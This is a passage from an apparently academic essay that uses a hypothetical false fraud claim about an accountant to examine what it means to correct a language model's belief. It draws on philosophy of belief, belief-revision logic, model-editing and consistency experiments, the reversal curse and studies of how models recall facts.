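- The people who rate answers during posttraining: models without this training can probably do the task as well.
- The developers: two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy produced words that refer.
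- The user who writes the prompt: a random process could happen to generate the same prompt.
- The reader: if interpretation were enough, marks that the wind made in sand could refer too. They still think this is the most promising of the four.

The problem disappears if the model has beliefs and intentions, because it can then introduce a name as a person would. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models do have beliefs and intentions, at least in the interpretationist sense. They are also somewhat sympathetic to the view that the invented names don't refer at all.

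Lindqvist might apply to a charity whose screening software replaces applicants' names with labels such as "Candidate C". If the model recognises her from her work history and marks Candidate C down for fraud, it has used the false claim even though no training text ever called her "Candidate C". A correction that works only when the name "Mara Lindqvist" appears would not prevent this.

A better correction would change what the philosopher François Recanati calls a mental file. In his view, a thinker keeps a file of information on each individual. The file is about the person the thinker is related to in the right way, such as by having read reports about them, even if the information fits someone else better. Different names can be linked to the same file. If a model had one file on Lindqvist, changing "convicted" to "witness" in it would correct the claim under every name linked to that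 file.

The idea also distinguishes two errors that look the same to a user. The file may contain a false entry, or it may mix information about two people. Suppose a dentist called Mara Lindqvist has a fraud conviction, and the model has merged her with the accountant. Deleting the conviction would clear the accountant but leave the model wrong about the dentist, so the developer would need to split the file. Whether models have anything like files is an empirical question, and evidence that some store a fact and its reverse separately counts against the simplest version of the idea.

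Suppose Lindqvist has married and is now called Mara Holm, one newspaper called her "M.L.", and she is her firm's finance director. The correction should hold however a user refers to her. But someone who doesn't know that Holm is Lindqvist can rationally believe that the court convicted Lindqvist and not Holm. So a tester should check whether the model connects the two names before counting a difference between its answers as a failed correction. The job title refers to whoever holds the post, so if Lindqvist leaves, the correction should stay with her and not pass to her successor.

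### Who does the correcting

"Correctable" can mean that a believer can revise a belief in response to evidence, or that an engineer can alter whatever produces it. Many philosophers treat the ability to revise as a mark of belief. Helton (2020) argues for this in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*. Someone with strong enough evidence against a belief ought rationally to revise it, but people can only have such an obligation if they are able to meet it. A believer must therefore be able to revise the belief with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has. The revision must be something she does, though it need not be voluntary. On this view, a state she could not revise in response to good evidence is not a belief, even if she acts on it and reasons from it.

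In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Carolina Flores reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people need the concept of belief for. She argues that one of its functions is to pick out attitudes that people can change by offering evidence, rather than by pressure or bullying. She requires only a capacity to respond to evidence, which distraction or a strong wish to keep the belief may block. Delusions are the standard counterexample, since some philosophers regard them as beliefs that do not respond to evidence at all. In *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (2021), Flores answers that people with delusions have the capacity but that other factors mask it. This defence makes her condition harder to test, because stubbornness alone no longer shows that the capacity is missing.

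An engineer can alter a thermostat, so the fact that an engineer can alter a model's state doesn't show that the state is a belief. Altering a belief this way may also be hard. In *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett imagines a surgeon who wires into a patient's brain the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When asked for the brother's name, the patient may invent one, along with a job and a family, in which case the surgeon has installed something that generates many beliefs. But he may instead be puzzled, because he knows he is an only child, which would mean the surgeon has installed only a sentence. A developer who changes "convicted" to "witness" in a model's answers about Lindqvist could find out which has happened by asking the model which side called Lindqvist to give evidence.

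When a person reads a court record and changes their mind, they respond to evidence, and the change usually lasts. In a language model, one often happens without the other. If a user pastes the record into the prompt and the model then calls Lindqvist a witness, the model has responded to evidence using abilities it already had, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. A change to the weights lasts, but it can be made without the model responding to any evidence.

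In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) describe editing and finetuning as external modifications rather than rational revision by the model. They also doubt that it yet makes sense to speak of evidence for a system without perception. That view seems too strict for a chatbot that searches the web, finds a court record and changes its answer about someone, at least within that conversation.

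Whether further training on documents counts as revision is less clear. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that ordinary training never requires a model to learn how to update its beliefs as the world changes, so a few more training steps may not draw on any such ability. But they also cite Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. The change could fairly be called revision if the model learned about Lindqvist's role from the court record because it had learned to trust court records, but not if someone just adjusted the weights until the model produced the word "witness".

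### Whether a model's beliefs ought to fit together

A weight change can leave the model in a better or worse state even if it is not belief revision. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether coherence norms, such as the requirement not to believe both a claim and its negation, apply to language models. A toaster, for example, is not irrational, because no norms of rationality apply to it.

Their answer depends on what a model's internal states are supposed to do. Being false is a defect in a belief but not in something imagined. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state fulfills its function if it helps prediction, even if it represents the world wrongly. Such a model need not be coherent, since the text it learns from is full of contradictions. Training that rewards truthful answers can give its states the further function of being true, and then they should also be consistent,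 because inconsistent claims cannot all be true.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and leave it open. The objection is especially strong for an obscure accountant, about whom the raters probably know nothing. But Hofweber and colleagues base their argument on the general purpose of the training, so it does not require anyone to have checked this particular claim.

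They also define how strongly a model believes a claim $p$. Ask "Is it the case that $p$?", and let $as(p)$ be the total probability of replies that assent and $ds(p)$ the total probability of replies that dissent. The model's credence, or strength of belief, is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

Suppose a model asked about Lindqvist's conviction gives replies that mean yes a probability of 0.09, replies that mean no 0.01, and refusals 0.90. Its credence is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. Because refusals are left out of this calculation, training the model to decline questions about her could leave its credence unchanged. The definition assumes that when the model does answer, it answers according to what it believes.

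There is also an argument that a model that aims at truth should have credences that obey the laws of probability. The Brier score adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. A model with credence 0.9 in the conviction and 0.8 in its negation scores 0.65 if the court convicted Lindqvist and 0.85 if it didn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score better in both cases, at about 0.41 and 0.61. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are credences that obey them and score better whatever the truth is.

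Hofweber and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether an incoherent model is failing to meet the norm of coherence or accurately reproducing inconsistent training text. If a model calls Lindqvist a witness in one answer and a convict in the next, the inconsistency alone does not show which it is doing.

### What should change along with the conviction

Logicians have studied since the 1980s how a set of beliefs should change when one of them turns out to be false. The dominant theory is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, $K$, that contains everything that follows logically from it. Let $C$ again stand for the claim that the court convicted Lindqvist. To revise $K$ by the denial of $C$, one first removes $C$, together with enough other sentences that $C$ no longer follows from what remains,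 and then adds the denial:

$$K * \neg C = (K \div C) + \neg C.$$

The revised set of beliefs should contain the new claim (success), not contradict itself (consistency), and keep as much of the old set as possible (minimal change).

Correcting the belief about Lindqvist means removing both the conviction and any prison term she supposedly served for it, because she could not have served a sentence for a conviction that never happened. Her presence at the trial should stay, since it is compatible with the correction and even follows from her having given evidence there.

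Now suppose that the model also believes that she lost her accounting licence. This is compatible with the correction, because accountants can lose their licences for other reasons, but the model may have inferred it from the conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes two people, Abe and Bob, who believe the same things but hold different ones as basic, and who therefore disagree after learning the same new fact. The same can happen with the licence:

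| Basic beliefs before the correction | Conclusion about the licence before | Conclusion after |
|---|---|---|
| The court convicted her; she lost her licence | She lost it | She lost it |
| The court convicted her; if it did, she lost her licence | She lost it | No opinion |
| The court convicted her; she lost her licence if and only if it did | She lost it | She kept it |

Each row starts from the same total set of beliefs, and each revision is consistent. The correct answer depends on why the model believed that she had lost the licence. More generally, Gärdenfors (1992) emphasises in *Belief Revision* that logic can show that some beliefs must be given up but not which ones.

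Gärdenfors contrasts two policies for such choices. Foundations theorists drop a belief when it loses its justification, so they would drop the belief that Lindqvist lost the licence if it rested only on the conviction. Coherence theorists do not keep track of where beliefs came from, and make the smallest change that restores sufficient coherence. A simple version of that policy would keep the belief about the licence. This would be a poor outcome for Lindqvist, because removing the conviction would leave one of its most damaging consequences in place. The foundations policy seems better for claims about people, but is hard to apply to a language model, which usually has no readable record of why it makes a claim.

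AGM's most disputed principle, recovery, also gives a bad result here. It requires that if someone removes a belief and later puts it back, every belief lost with it returns. Suppose that a model gives up the belief that Lindqvist has any criminal conviction, and with it the belief that she has one for fraud. It then learns that she has an old conviction for fare-dodging, so it again believes that she has a conviction. By recovery, the belief that she was convicted of fraud returns too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which someone wrongly believes that a man called George is a mass murderer, and he turns out to be a shoplifter. Theories that revise only the basic beliefs can avoid this result.

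The success requirement is also questionable because some proposed corrections are false. A person with a real conviction may ask a company to "correct" the record. Logicians have developed forms of revision that let a believer reject new information or accept only part of it. A developer who has checked the court record wants the correction to succeed every time, but a chatbot should not accept whatever a user tells it about Lindqvist.

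### Model editing as belief revision

Hase and colleagues argue that people who edit language models have inherited these problems, and list twelve that remain open. Some concern what the edited model should believe. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should believe that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are something else. Likewise, "the court did not convict Lindqvist" leaves open whether she was acquitted, never faced a charge or only gave evidence. A correction should therefore include what she actually did.

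Researchers who edit models' beliefs mostly test whether they can replace a true answer with a false one, although Hase and colleagues cite evidence that this is easier than correcting a mistake. An edit usually consists of a question and a new answer, with no source or context. If the model simulates many speakers, it is unclear whose belief the edit changes.

For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, the question about the licence has a numerical answer. Let $L$ be the claim that Lindqvist lost it. Then

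$$P(L) = P(L \mid C)\,P(C) + P(L \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C).$$

Suppose 80% of convicted accountants lose their licences, 1% of others do, and the reasoner knows nothing else about her licence. If a correction lowers the probability that she was convicted from 0.95 to 0.01, the probability that she lost her licence should fall from 0.76 to about 0.02. In real cases nobody knows these figures exactly, and people may reasonably disagree about them.

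Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by creating an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They used the database Wikidata to generate 204 million tokens of simple sentences, covering 100,000 facts. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where someone studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on these sentences until it had memorised over 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences.

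They then tested 5,000 edits. For each one, they briefly finetuned the language model to change a fact and gave the Bayesian model the same fact as strong new evidence. In cases where the new fact should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's 97% of the time before the edit and 1% of the time afterwards. In one case they changed the university where a woman had studied. Her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not make the inference.

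The edits worked almost every time and hardly changed answers about other people. Across all the edits, agreement on the same kind of fact about someone else fell only from 92% to 91%. This is mildly encouraging about spillover, though the test did not cover namesakes. The language model also failed to connect logically related sentences. It could give the new fact as its answer without assigning a higher probability to the statement that the fact was true.

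The 1% figure comes from one editing method and a small model that had not learned what "and" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can give the corrected answer, leave other people's facts almost untouched and still miss nearly every consequence of the correction.

### A checklist for a successful correction

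A correction of the claim about Lindqvist should meet these conditions:

1. The model says that she gave evidence for the prosecution and that the court did not convict her, however the user words the question.
2. It says the same about Mara Holm, "M.L." and the firm's finance director, wherever it can tell that these are Lindqvist, and it applies the correction to new labels such as "Candidate C".
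3. Its claims about namesakes, her successor and the person whom the court did convict stay as they were.
4. The supposed prison term goes, and her profession and presence at the trial stay.
5. It claims that she lost her licence only if it has some reason other than the conviction.
6. It no longer counts the conviction against her in tasks that do not mention the trial, such as ranking treasurers.
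7. The correction lasts into new conversations. It survives a user's bare insistence and unrelated news about her, but the model can still respond to good new evidence.

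## Evidence from repeated questioning

The easiest way to study the false claim about Mara Lindqvist is to ask a chatbot about her many times. She could do this herself, because it requires no access to the model's weights. But she can learn little from the share of answers that contain the claim unless she also knows how the answers vary.

### Two models that make the claim equally often

Suppose a tester writes ten phrasings of the question about Lindqvist's part in the trial and asks each one many times, always in a new conversation. Two models each state in 60% of their answers that the court convicted her. A chance-driven model gives that answer with probability 0.6 on every phrasing, while a wording-driven model gives it every time on six phrasings and never on the other four.

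Score an answer 1 if it contains the claim and 0 if it does not. Let $p_j$ be the rate of false answers on phrasing $j$ and $\bar p$ the overall rate. The total variance of the scores is then $\bar p(1-\bar p) = 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for both models, and it splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{10}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}_{\text{within phrasings}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{10}\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between phrasings}}$$

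For the chance-driven model, every $p_j$ equals 0.6, so all of the variance is within phrasings and the share between them is 0. The wording-driven model always gives the same answer to a given phrasing, so all of the variance is between phrasings. That variance is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24, and the share is 1.

The chance-driven pattern suggests that the model gives "convicted" a slightly higher probability than "witness" however the user words the question. This difference could reflect a guess or a weak association between her name and fraud. If the company set the chatbot to always pick the most probable token, the same weights might produce the claim every time.

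The wording-driven pattern suggests that something in the six phrasings prompts the claim. Perhaps they all mention fraud, or ask why the court convicted her. A prompt-dependent output would produce this pattern, but so would a stored fact that the model retrieves only for some wordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) favours an explanation similar to the second for true facts. It suggests that a model that answers a question correctly and then fails a paraphrase may have the knowledge but not give it reliably. The tester could learn more by removing the word "fraud" from the six phrasings and adding it to the other four.

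With only ten answers per phrasing, the observed rates would differ by chance, and this calculation would attribute about 9% of the chance-driven model's variance to differences between phrasings when the true share is 0. Answers to the same prompt also tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) collected 2,400 answers to 120 requests for professionals such as estate agents, and calculated that they carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. In the wording-driven case, ten answers to each of ten phrasings reveal no more about an eleventh phrasing than one answer to each would. A tester with a limited budget should therefore usually add phrasings before collecting more answers to each one.

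The split also depends on what the tester measures. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to sampling. For fluency, the prompt accounted for 4% and sampling for 34%. Most of the rest came from the choice of model. Because the split varies with the measure, no general figure can be applied to a claim about a person.

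### Paraphrase tests and semantic entropy

Researchers first ran paraphrase tests on models that filled in blanks. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations. ParaRel uses facts from the database Wikidata and counts a model as consistent if it gives the same answer in every pattern for a fact (*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, 2023). BERT and its relatives, the leading models of the time, generally did badly. The measure ignores accuracy by design, so a model that gave the same false answer in every pattern would count as perfectly consistent.

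Semantic entropy measures variation between samples instead. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in 2024 to detect arbitrary errors. The method samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, treating two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. It then computes

$$H = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of an answer with meaning $c$. If the chance-driven model calls Lindqvist a witness whenever it does not call her a convict, its semantic entropy is about 0.67 on every phrasing. The wording-driven model's is 0 if it has one fixed alternative answer. A tester who used only one phrasing would get a warning about the chance-driven model and none about the wording-driven one, although both make the claim equally often.

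Across 30 combinations of task and model, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a simpler entropy measure that treats rewordings as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues also tested biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but few other biographies online. They broke the texts into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and had GPT-4 answer those questions afresh. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

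Semantic entropy would not have helped with a false claim that was the same in every sample. Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, and Tan and colleagues later measured it. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy ranked an error that varied between samples above a correct answer 88% of the time. It ranked an error that never varied above a correct answer only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

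### What agreement means in newer models

Newer models seem to depend less on wording, at least for some questions. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always gave the same yes-or-no answer to rephrased versions of a question, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured the similarity of longer answers from 42 models. Similarity averaged 0.82 for answers to the same prompt and 0.78 for answers to paraphrases of it.

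Texts this similar can still state different facts. Two biographies of Lindqvist that differed only in the words "convict" and "witness" would probably get a very high similarity score. High scores are therefore consistent with Ganesh and colleagues' finding that a new prompt format changed models' answers to more than half of a set of medical questions.

Consistency also depends on how a company runs a model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first, with the same weights in both modes. Althoubi asked them each problem eight times and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to it coincide:

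$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number of times the wrong answer $a$ appears. If five of eight wrong answers described Lindqvist as a convict and three described her as the judge, $C$ would be 26/56, or about 0.46. Switching reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a mathematics test. The effect remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong both with and without reasoning.

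Reasoning also made errors rarer. Althoubi did not test facts about people, but if the same holds for them, a model that reasons first would make fewer false claims and repeat the remaining ones more consistently. The model could then make a claim about Lindqvist occasionally without reasoning but consistently with it, even though its weights are the same.

Even if a model gives the same answer every time it is asked, this does not show that it will keep that answer when the prompt is misleading. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all of thirty samples and added misleading material to the prompt. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing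 on Jacob Palis.

Xu and colleagues propose a score that also covers $m$ related questions:

$$S = \hat p(\text{target}) \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\Big)^{1/m}$$

In the original version, each $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers. For a false claim, a tester could instead count the answers that fit the claim. Suppose a model always says that the court convicted Lindqvist, says in 90% of answers that she has a criminal record, in 50% that she served a sentence, and in 20% that she would make an unsuitable treasurer. Its score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or about 0.45.

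Among facts that models had answered with perfect consistency, the 35% with the highest scores lost 11 to 19 points of accuracy under pressure from simulated peers, depending on the model, while the 35% with the lowest scores lost 23 to 29. So related knowledge gives some protection, but not much. A false claim would probably be somewhat harder to correct through the prompt if the model also asserts the claim's consequences.

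### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer who B is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A tester could write a hundred phrasings of a question and still miss it if they all begin with Lindqvist's name.

They invented celebrities, so that no model could have read about them before, and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts always put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."), and others put the description first. The results depended almost entirely on the order:

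| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% |

When the model had been trained only on text that put the name before the description, prompting it with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. So it was not just failing to put a weak association into words. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

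Berglund and colleagues then asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son. This experiment is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training text, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

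Later work traced much of the problem to the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on one reversal task and Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions. Ordinary next-word training still failed in the 2026 experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues, even though the models had seen many other facts in both directions. Adding masked text to the training raised accuracy to 17% on facts about nonsense words and to almost 100% in a small artificial world.

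A reverse question is fair only if the original fact supports an answer to it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines reversal as inverting a relation rather than swapping words. "Lindqvist is an accountant" does not imply that any accountant someone mentions is Lindqvist, but "The court convicted Lindqvist" supports an answer to "Whom did the court convict?" if the trial had only one defendant.

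The curse does not apply to facts in the prompt. If a user pastes in an article that says "A is B", GPT-4 can easily work out who B is. A chatbot that retrieves an article about the trial may therefore name Lindqvist in reply to a question that the model alone could not answer. A tester should ask the reverse question both with and without web search.

### Measuring associations with a named person

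In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) measured what models have learned about individuals by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to different statements about a person, without asking the model questions. Staufer's dataset, WikiMem, contains more than 5,000 test statements for 243 properties of people in Wikidata, including occupation, blood type and "convicted of". For each property, it also has 100 values taken from other people as alternatives to the true one.

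The starting point is a sentence's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model finds the sentence more probable:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

This figure alone would be misleading. "Teacher" is a fairly probable occupation for anyone, and a Scandinavian-looking name makes Swedish citizenship more probable whether or not the model has any information about its owner. Staufer therefore calibrates the score of value $v$ for person $h$:

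$$s(h,v) = \big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is a generic subject such as "this person", and $\tilde h$ stands for similar-looking names, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The score measures how much the real name raises the probability of the value, minus how much similar names raise it. Staufer sets $\alpha$ to 1, so the generic terms cancel and the score is the average NLL with the similar names minus the NLL with the real one.

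Staufer treats the model as having learned the association if the true value scores higher than all the alternatives. The strict version of the test requires this on all eleven wordings of a statement. Staufer also measures the strength of an association by how many standard deviations the true value's lead exceeds the typical gap between candidates.

The experiment covered 200 people, half with a high web presence and half with a low one, and 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters. It used only the five most common properties: occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship. Every model had learned more about the people with a high web presence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 38.8% for that group and 22.4% for the other.

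When Staufer required only one successful wording instead of all eleven, the same model's rate for well-known people rose above 80% on every property. Many of its associations therefore seem to depend on how the question is worded. Staufer suggests that the more lenient test may be the relevant one under European data protection law, where it matters whether someone could extract the information by reasonably likely means.

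The link with model size is less clear. The smallest model had learned few associations, with a rate of 4.4% for lesser-known people, but larger models did not always have higher rates. The rate was 11.7% for Pythia 6.9B and 9.5% for Pythia 12B, and it fell from 22.4% to 18.7% between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The strength of the associations tended to increase with size, from 2.73 in the smallest model to 3.77 in the largest. Larger models thus seem to form stronger associations, but not necessarily more of them.

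WikiMem measures association with true values, so it would need to be adapted for Lindqvist. The candidates should include statements that she has no conviction and that she gave evidence. If "fraud" were simply entered as her value for "convicted of", all the alternatives would be other crimes, and fraud might rank first only because her name appears near the word. It would also help to compare her with witnesses from other fraud trials, whose names also appear near "fraud", because a scrambled version of her name would not. Even then, a high rank would not show that a model would volunteer the claim. Forced-choice tests of edited models have the same limitation.

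### One degree of belief behind many responses

WikiMem tests each property separately, whereas Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number could account for many kinds of response to the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. Models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

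For each case, they collected 16 responses in separate queries. One was a numerical probability, two were ratings on a scale, and thirteen were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds. They assumed that a hidden degree of belief $z$, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of them. For a yes-or-no decision $j$,

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

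where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln(x/(1-x))$. The condition on $\beta_j$ means that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode almost any behaviour, and successful prediction would say little about belief.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the model on some cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from part of the responses and predicted the rest. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable language models. Allowing $z$ two dimensions instead of one gave no detectable improvement.

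In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. If this carried over to Lindqvist, asking a model how likely it is that the court convicted her would be an easy way to predict how it would rank her as a treasurer, and that would satisfy many interpretationists.

But it may not carry over, because Smolin and Wilder's models judged cases from information in the prompt, whereas the claim about Lindqvist would have to come from the weights. The reversal curse shows that models can use a fact in the prompt far more flexibly than one they learned in training. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with facts the models learned in training about many obscure people.

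Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can differ between conversations. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about each case and then sampled several probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variance in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model might therefore conclude in one conversation that a person was convicted and in another that the person was a witness, and then answer consistently within each.

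### How easily an answer changes

Two models that state the same probability can still differ in how much evidence it would take to change it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight (in a different sense from the weights of a network). They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses gives the next head a probability of

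$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.5. If the next toss is a head, the estimate rises to 0.60 in the first case but only to about 0.51 in the second.

Li and colleagues gave models 64 tosses either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. The two forms give an ideal observer the same evidence. They selected cases in which a model's two estimates agreed to within 0.02, then added the same 16 new tosses to each form. In four of the six models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In a fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. In the sixth, the two estimates moved by similar amounts.

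To measure weight, they varied the old and new proportions of heads and estimated how strongly each affected the final answer. If $a$ is the effect of the old proportion, $S$ the effect of the new one and $m$ the number of new tosses, the weight is

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses, $w$ is 64. Across nine models with up to 397 billion parameters, $w$ ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and larger models were no closer to 64. When some of the models wrote out the counts before answering, $w$ ranged from 58 to 67 for both forms. Li and colleagues conclude that these models estimate the evidence behind an answer again each time from the text in their context, rather than keeping track of it.

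The experiments covered neither facts about people nor beliefs that came from finetuning or editing, but they do show that a tester should ask again after the first answer. If two models both give a probability of 0.9 that the court convicted Lindqvist, the tester could show each the same court record and repeat the question. One might drop to 0.1 and the other only to 0.8.

The same applies after a correction. Li and colleagues also changed some models' estimates by altering their activations directly. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A model that has just learned to call Lindqvist a witness might answer every direct question correctly, then revert to its earlier answer when a user mentions an old rumour.

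### Different causes of a consistent answer

Suppose a model's answers state that the court convicted Lindqvist, in every sample, on every phrasing and in both directions, and it is hard to get the model to retract the claim. Sampling chance and a quirk of wording would then be poor explanations, and it would be reasonable to attribute to the model a disposition to make the claim. The cause of the disposition would still be unknown.

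Repeated answers may agree because they draw on the same source outside the model's weights, such as a retrieved web page or hidden instructions. Switching off search would test whether a web page is the cause, but users usually cannot remove the hidden instructions.

Comparing models from different developers can also help show whether a claim was learned or made up. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer to a question in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. So if several unrelated models all give the answer that the court convicted Lindqvist, they are more likely to have learned it from the same article than to have each made it up.

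A fixed persona is another possible cause, since the model answers nearly all ordinary questions as the Assistant. A tester can ask the model to play someone else, or question the base model if the developer has released it. However, a new character that drops the claim might just be less well informed or less truthful.

If the claim persists through all of this, a stored state in the weights becomes a more plausible explanation. Researchers still cannot tell from outputs alone whether one state drives every answer or many separately learned responses happen to agree. To find out, they have to examine the model's activations, for instance with truth probes, and change them to see which answers change together.

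## Evidence from inside the model

A language model's activations are long lists of numbers, called vectors, which the network computes for every token in a text. Llama 3.3 70B uses 8,192 numbers per token. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. These vectors, called activations, change with every prompt while the weights stay the same. So a stored fact would have to be in the weights, but it can affect an answer only through the activations.

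### How a model recalls a fact about a person

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the basic pathway in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are now old models. They used unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly continued with "Apple". For "Mara Lindqvist works as an", the steps would be roughly these:

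1. The program splits the name into tokens, perhaps "Mara", "Lind" and "qvist". Attention in the early layers combines them at the last one.
2. The early feed-forward networks add attributes of Lindqvist to the activations at "qvist". These may include her profession, her firm and the trial, whichever of them the sentence is about.
3. Information about what the sentence asks for moves from "works as an" to the final position, where the model will predict the next token.
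4. Attention in later layers copies the matching attribute from "qvist" to the final position, and the model predicts "accountant".

To test the second step, Geva and colleagues translated the activations at the last token of a name into the words that scored highest. For the American footballer Joe Montana, these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share averaged about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the name's tokens before any layer had processed them. To test the last step, the researchers blocked the final position from using information from the name in a range of middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

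The experiment covered only correct predictions, and attention-based extraction appeared in about 70% of them. False claims might be extracted the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

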